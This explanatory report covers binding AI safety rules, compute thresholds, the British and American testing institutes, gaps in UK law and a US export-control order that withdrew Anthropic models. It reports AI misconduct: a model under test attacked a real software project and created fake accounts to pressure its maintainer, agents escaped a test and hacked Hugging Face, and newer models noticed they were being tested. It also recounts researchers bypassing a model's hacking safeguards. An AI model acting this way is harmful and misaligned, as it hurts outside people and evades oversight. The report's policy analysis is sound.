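# Binding government rules for AI safety, national safety institutes and public funding of evaluation

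## What makes a safety rule binding, and what AI safety institutes do

AI safety regulation consists of the legal duties that governments place on developers of advanced artificial intelligence and the public bodies that test the developers' systems. It mostly concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The strictest duties tend to fall on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Legislators worry that these models could help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, or could act outside their operators' control. In response to these worries, leading American companies made voluntary commitments, announced at the White House in July 2023. Binding rules now exist in the European Union, South Korea, China and several US states.

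A rule is binding when a public authority or a court can enforce it with an order or a penalty. A voluntary commitment can't be enforced this way. Google, for example, had pledged to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. Ayobami (2025) points out in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that the public then had no assurance that Google had run safety tests before the release. If the pledge had been a legal requirement, a regulator could have set a deadline for publishing the card and fined Google for missing it.

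A rule can become binding before the regulator has the power to enforce it. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). During that first year, the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring the duties.

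### Mechanisms, and five questions to ask of them

Most laws and bills in this field combine several of the following mechanisms.

- A disclosure duty makes a developer publish information, such as test results or its safety framework, the written plan for which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level.
- Information and inspection powers let an authority demand documents or examine a model itself. They can reach trade secrets and security details that no one would want published.
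- Mandatory testing obliges the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. When this happens before the public can use the model, it counts as pre-release testing.
- In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer meets its safety duties and follows its own stated plans.
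- An incident report notifies an authority that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.
- Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a covered model without official permission.
- An order to stop halts a particular training run, release or service. It comes too late for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can already have copied.
- Fines put a price on a breach whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
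- Liability lets people who have suffered harm sue the developer for compensation.

Mechanisms with the same name can differ widely in strength. An audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies a key question for any law that requires audits: which standards they should use beyond companies' own policies and existing regulations. The paper also urges caution about liability shields, which would protect developers from some lawsuits in return for steps such as submitting to an audit. It argues that granting a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

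To understand any regime, it therefore helps to ask whom it covers, what they must do, who checks compliance, who can stop a release, and what the penalty is for a breach. Google's pledge covered companies that chose to sign, and they had to publish information about their models. No outside authority checked compliance, only Google could hold back Gemini, and the company drew some criticism for the breach. Statutes can be strong on some of these points and weak on others, since a law may carry a heavy fine but still leave every release decision with the developer.

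### Compute thresholds

AI laws often use a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine whom they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its provider extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same figure. Compute appeals to legislators because, as Ayobami notes, officials can quantify and detect it more easily than algorithms or data, and it tends to rise with capability.

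For large language models the European Commission offers a common approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. D is the number of training tokens, or word fragments, and a token counts again each time training repeats it. The 6 comes from the work per parameter and token: about two operations to run the token through the model, and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens gives

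6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is twelve times the EU line and a fifth above 10^26. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. An error of that size would not matter for this model under EU law, but it could put the same model on either side of a line at 10^26.

The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so P must include only the active ones, which lowers the count considerably. Developers can also calculate the number of operations from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved.

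Thresholds like these can miss capable models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives a reported figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is above the European threshold but below 10^26. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that ranked among the strongest open-weight models when it appeared in late 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

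One reason is that training methods keep improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how algorithms need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Developers can also build on existing models. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with further training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger parent model. The Commission's counting rules include the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the parent model.

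A developer can also do some of the computing later, when the model answers questions, and a count of training operations leaves this out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 training operations if the model answered in one pass. A model trained with only 10^24 might reach the same capability by reasoning longer or sampling many answers.

Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, which seems their most defensible use. Under Ayobami's proposal, the rules would automatically cover every developer above 10^26, and regulators would decide case by case whether to cover those between 10^24 and 10^26, considering for instance whether a model shows signs of autonomous planning. The precedent is American banking law, which lets the Federal Reserve choose which banks with assets between $100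 billion and $250 billion face its tougher requirements.

### The safety institutes

In November 2023, around the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave three reasons for a government to do this work. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results of company tests, and some tests required secret national security knowledge that only governments hold. The UK institute was to evaluate advanced systems, conduct research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

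According to the paper, the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Its American counterpart was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards agency, so its tasks focused more on standards. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) listed standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers.

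By the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records the ambition of ten countries and the EU to build an international network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November that year with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not among them. The members planned to share research, run joint tests, develop common ways of interpreting results and bring in countries at all levels of development.

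During 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work would not change. Its stated scope did narrow somewhat, because the founding document had listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the early priorities for evaluation.

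In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers, leading evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, assessing foreign AI systems, and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). It has the same ten members, and the UK coordinates it.

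The institutes' everyday work has changed less than their names suggest. They test models, study how to test them better, advise governments and help to write standards. In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and get a model to show its full ability, which is called capability elicitation. This matters for law because a duty to test achieves little if a developer can pick an evaluator whose settings make the model look less capable.

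Safety institutes usually have no power over AI developers. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the British institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release. Developers can also withdraw access whenever they like. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found almost no evaluation body with power to act on its findings. Such power would not solve everything, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. But without that power, a worrying result leads to action only if the developer chooses to act or another authority can force it to.

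### The case for binding rules and the case for voluntary ones

Competition is probably the strongest argument for making safety rules binding. A developer that pauses for safety work falls behind one that does not, so each has a reason to promise less or interpret its promises loosely. Ayobami finds this problem in a safety framework from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In the version current in early 2025, the company reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached or approached a danger level without adequate protections, so its promise depended on what competitors did. A rule binding all developers would remove that reason to weaken safeguards, at least where the law applies.

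The plans also differ in when they call for mitigations. Meta's framework called for them only once a model had every capability that a threat scenario required, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. One company could therefore judge a model dangerous while another judged a similar model fit for release.

Company frameworks also lack an outside check. Google DeepMind's own council reviews how the company implements its framework. Rost notes that when Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, in ways that outside observers described as a weakening, no external body could demand a justification. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations made the same complaint in a letter to the US Senate on 16 September. They wrote that recent voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory standards and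 independent audits.

Those who favour voluntary rules, or at least want to start with them, cite speed and flexibility. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, observes that officials and companies can draft a voluntary framework quickly and revise it as the technology changes, while a bill may be out of date before it leaves committee. The EU has already faced a version of this problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's compute threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon cross it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

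Expertise is also scarce. Ayobami, who wants binding rules, accepts that developers are better placed than regulators to evaluate their own models, and the European Commission promised to take into account during enforcement that outside evaluators were still developing their methods. This is a serious problem for mandatory testing, but it also weakens the voluntary approach, because officials who cannot judge a safety report will learn little from it whether it is compulsory or voluntary.

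Voluntary rules can also shape law. Companies' safety frameworks grew out of "if-then commitments", which require a developer to have certain protections in place once a model has a certain capability. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), these frameworks later informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York.

Voluntary rules do not always become binding, as Liu shows with two American cases. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. Federal auditors built their yearly reviews around it in 2016, and in 2017 an executive order made agencies adopt it, with their technology budgets at stake. Several states then gave companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they followed recognised standards of this kind. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also began as voluntary principles,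 in 2012. A draft law followed in 2015, but industry and consumer advocates both attacked it, and no member of Congress introduced it.

Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government controlled the agencies' budgets and could set terms for its contractors, but it had no similar power over Facebook or Google. She thinks it could now use its purchases of AI to influence developers in the same way. The cybersecurity case only partly supports this, because the framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure. Purchasing rules can shape what a developer sells to the government, but they don't give officials the power to stop a release to everyone else.

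## United Kingdom: a testing institute without legal powers

Three years after founding its institute, Britain still has no law on frontier models, so the AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer consents. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that under this arrangement nobody can be sure that the institute will see a new model before the public does, that companies will report incidents, or that anything will happen if the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

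### How the institute gets models and tests them

The institute's website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, brief the prime minister directly, as in their November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Commons committee attributes the institute's success to developers' cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to protect both.

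Developers supply models by agreement, and the version tested may differ from the one the public gets. Public models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so testing one would show how well the refusals hold, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. To measure that, evaluators need a version with the safeguards switched off, which normally only the developer can provide.

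The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models performed in late 2026 on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack safely. In April, on an easier range, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence.

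Zero Energy is the hardest of these ranges. It has stronger security controls than the April network, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find unintended routes rather than a weakness that someone had hidden.

The institute repeated the test because a single success could be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all twelve of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in eleven, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model included for comparison, failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing,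 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The safeguards were off during the test, so the result does not show what a member of the public could get the model to do. The simulated company had no security team, and a real team might notice an intruder within five hours. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, which made the range easier by an unknown amount. Even so, the jump from the April network to this one in eight months is large.

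The institute published the result on 1 December, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already available to the public. It said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models for cyber risk. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). No British authority had the power to make OpenAI delay or change the model.

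### The incident of July 2026

Testing a model with its safeguards off carries risk. In July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

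The model might have mistaken the project for part of the simulation. To check, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

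Once evaluators have removed a model's safeguards, the test environment is the main protection for everyone else, and in July it did not contain the model. The setup error in the Zero Energy range endangered nobody, but it also shows that an expert body can misconfigure a test. If Parliament gives the institute a legal right to access models, it would make sense to also set rules for the institute on containment and internet access, and to require it to report its own incidents. Both published accounts of the July incident come from organisations with a stake in it, the one that ran the test and the one that built the model.

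Companies have had similar failures. In the same month, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

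### Where voluntary access has fallen short

Doubts about voluntary access arose soon after the institute was founded. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to give governments early access to their models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 some of them had not done so, and the institute could not carry out all the pre-release tests that the government had planned as a focus of its work. The science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

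The committee did not yet ask for a new AI law. It thought Britain was right to leave AI to each sector's existing regulators, as the summary on wired-gov shows. But it said the next government should be ready to legislate if those regulators lacked the powers they needed, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting access to frontier models in 2026. Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law requiring access would not have been enough to solve this problem, because a developer would have had to break either the American ban or the British law, or keep its model out of Britain.

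Access to a model also does not ensure that the public learns what the evaluators found. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business and science committee, complained to the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

### Ten gaps in British law

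In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, Byrne's committee identified ten gaps in the British framework. Events in the preceding months illustrate several of them.

1. **Acceptable risk.** Britain has no official definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Developers set their own danger levels in their safety frameworks.
2. **Access to models.** No authority has a statutory power to demand a model for testing.
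3. **Verification.** No independent body has to confirm a company's claims about safety.
4. **Internal use.** Companies train models and use them internally before release, with too few controls and no enforceable duty to contain them. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of a test.
5. **Evidence before release.** A developer does not have to show that a model is safe before putting it on the market.
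6. **Incident reports.** Developers have no general duty to report incidents. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in 2026, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this, as a cybersecurity executive pointed out to Muncaster.
7. **Power to stop.** No authority can restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model.
8. **Irreversible release.** Safeguards are weakest where mistakes last longest. Any check on an open-weight model has to come before its developer publishes it.
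9. **Liability and redress.** People who suffer harm have inadequate means of getting compensation.
10. **Whistleblowers.** Employees who report dangers lack sufficient protection. In October the committee had taken evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who left over safety concerns, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

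Closing one of these gaps would often achieve little unless others were closed too. An authority that can halt a model needs to examine it first and hear about incidents in time to act. It also needs a definition of unacceptable risk, or a company could challenge every order as arbitrary.

The committee recommends remedies for all ten gaps. It proposes a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause or ban models. It also argues that no single kind of law will be enough, and sets out five approaches that it thinks may have to work together:

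- targeted laws against known risks
- a general duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a system violates
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety

The committee wants a combination because the first two approaches have different weaknesses. Targeted rules specify exactly what a developer must do, but they go out of date and miss dangers that nobody foresaw. A general duty to prevent harm covers unforeseen dangers, but a developer may not know in advance what would satisfy it.

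Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a similar conclusion in September from different evidence. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covered existing harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The report found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot or prevent harm.

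That committee called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). This remit is much wider than a regulator of frontier models would need. The AI Security Institute could not easily take it on, because it gave up work on bias when it changed its name in 2025.

### The AI bill that never came

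The Labour Party had promised legislation before either committee asked for it. The party won the July 2024 election under Keir Starmer with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers then planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

The government repeatedly postponed the consultation on the bill. A speaker at an evidence session in the UK Parliament reported rumours of a delay into the following year, and also worried about the bill's scope. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", so the speaker expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. A bill about a few future models could stay short and avoid burdening most businesses, but it would disappoint people whose main concern was discrimination, copyright or the AI products already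 in use.

By the summer of 2026 the government still had no bill. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker urged it to give up its "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and legislate across all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The disagreement continued under Andy Burnham's government. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address.

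### New powers through a cyber security bill

The government has meanwhile sought some powers over AI developers through another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as health, energy and water. It would toughen security rules for these services, bring data centres and managed IT providers into the regime, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and raise fines, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

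In his October speech Narayan announced amendments on AI-powered attacks and on "loss-of-control" risks, in which a system acts outside its operators' control. He wanted organisations to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and the authorities to be able to review them properly. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's official purpose is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

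Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly, as one that would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models. Companies that did not comply could face sanctions. A foreign developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model, or a product built on its open-weight model.

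Both descriptions can be true because much depends on rules that do not yet exist. The government intends to consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers that an act gives them. An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of mandatory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She added that companies would have to monitor what their agents are doing, because they cannot promptly report an incident they discover weeks later.

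Smith's main complaint is the lack of scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, which left Monday 26 October as probably the only real chance to examine it. That seems a fair criticism, since the clause could apply to every major AI developer. Byrne's committee has said it will assess the bill's new protections against the evidence it hears on companies' testing and incident reporting.

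On 30 November the bill was still not law. The Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it, and promised a further amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services too. The omission of those services had become more awkward the week before, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham believed AI tools had assisted the attack.

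If the clause works as Smith describes, it would partly fill the gaps on access, verification and incident reports. It looks less suited to stopping a dangerous release, because a developer becomes a critical supplier when an essential service depends on its model, usually after the model has gone on sale. The clause would also not obviously help whistleblowers or people seeking compensation.

### Would a British law cost Britain access to models?

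Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposes a general duty to test models before release. He told the BBC on 6 December that if Britain took such a legal step, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). He said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that a country with rules but no companies to apply them to would be no better off than one with companies but no rules. Officials also fear that American companies might withdraw the institute's early access if Britain created a regulator.

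The objection has some force. Most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, as the Commons committee acknowledges. Britain also needs these models to defend its computer systems. Government teams have fixed more than 400 flaws in public-sector software that they found using frontier AI. A safety law could leave the country less safe if it kept the newest models from British defenders while attackers had them.

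Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith treats this as a warning about regulation, but Britain had no law on frontier models, so other causes must explain its figure. The comparison cannot establish that the EU's AI Act caused the difference between the UK and the EU. Even if the Act caused all of it, it would have affected about four releases in a hundred, and some of those would only have been delayed.

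Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A foreign company would then have to choose between accepting a test and giving up its British customers. How well this works depends on how much those customers are worth to the company. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so it has less bargaining power, and an unusually burdensome demand might well drive some developers away. A short test by an institute that many of them already work with is a more modest demand.

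The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight ones, for testing before commercial release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) also reports that she contrasted worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year with the institute's £80 million. She and Reynolds disagree about whether testing should become a requirement, though she did not necessarily want Britain to impose it alone.

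The American block on foreign testers weakens the case for relying on goodwill. Britain lost access for a time even though it had passed no law that anyone could object to. The institute's access is fragile, as ministers say, but this is true even without a law, because access depends on the consent of companies and a foreign government.

Burnham's answer is to seek international rules. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four principles on 30 November:

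- People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

In the institute's letter, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, although they stressed how uncertain this was. They said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

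An agreement of this kind would meet Reynolds's objection if the United States and China joined it, since developers could not escape the rules by avoiding Britain. National authorities would still need to enforce it. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, which British law currently gives nobody the right to do. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles, Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and the government has kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before the negotiations end.

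## United States: federal testing agreements and the use of export controls

In the United States, as in Britain, the government's testing body relies on developers' consent and cannot stop a release. In June 2026, however, the federal government used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for all users, including Americans, for almost three weeks.

### CAISI and its agreements with developers

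The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. It has no regulatory powers and currently lacks a legal basis, which bills now before Congress would provide.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026. CAISI evaluates models before release and can test them again afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced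 or removed, as they do in Britain. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. Any order to stop a model would have to come from another part of the government.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces it to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Much of the order is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Its third section, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

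1. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the development of a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials.
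3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify.
4. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
5. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The threshold is based on what a model can do, so it could cover an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But it considers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers also cannot work out in advance where the threshold is. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that they can do little to challenge a finding, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard for the decision.

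A rejected draft of the order from May allowed up to 90 days of early access, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order's 30 days run before release to trusted partners, so a public launch could come considerably later.

Most of this is optional for developers, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. This is probably true of models already on sale, which the agency can test without the developer's help. But the order does not give the NSA power to demand a model that a developer has not released.

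The section ends with a disclaimer that it may not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers only that section, and the order elsewhere preserves departments' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Anthropic therefore could not have relied on the disclaimer ten days later, when Commerce imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

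### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking.

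Amazon researchers found a way around some of this protection. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

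Lutnick expressed concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

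Anthropic also disputed that the bypass mattered. It later gave the same task to other models, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could check it.

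In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem and said its unwillingness to address the government's concerns had damaged trust. Both accounts could be true, because a company can be right about how serious a flaw is and still handle officials badly.

### How an export rule can withdraw a product at home

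When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, American export law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, giving the technology to a German engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to Germany.

To comply with the letter, Anthropic would have had to separate American citizens and permanent residents from all its other users. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. A machine tool manufacturer usually knows its customers and might have kept selling to most of them under a similar order. An online service with hundreds of millions of users had to shut out everyone, at least until it could build a system for checking nationality.

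Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented. It was also a sharp change in policy for an administration that had dropped the Biden-era export rule on model weights in May 2025 and signed an order against state AI laws that December.

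The method depends on the developer's control over its model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers reached it through online services, but a letter to a developer could not stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. The legal basis for restricting such a model is also weaker. Export regulations exempt software that is already in wide circulation, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, and there is a strong argument that the exemption would cover weights anyone can download.

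The government's legal position is stronger before a model's weights are published. Giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology, but it is less clear that letting them chat with a model on a company's servers does. An export letter could therefore have a stronger legal basis against a plan to publish weights than it had against Fable 5. But Commerce would have to learn of the plan in time, and its letters would do little about a model that a Chinese company had trained and published in China.

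### How the two models came back

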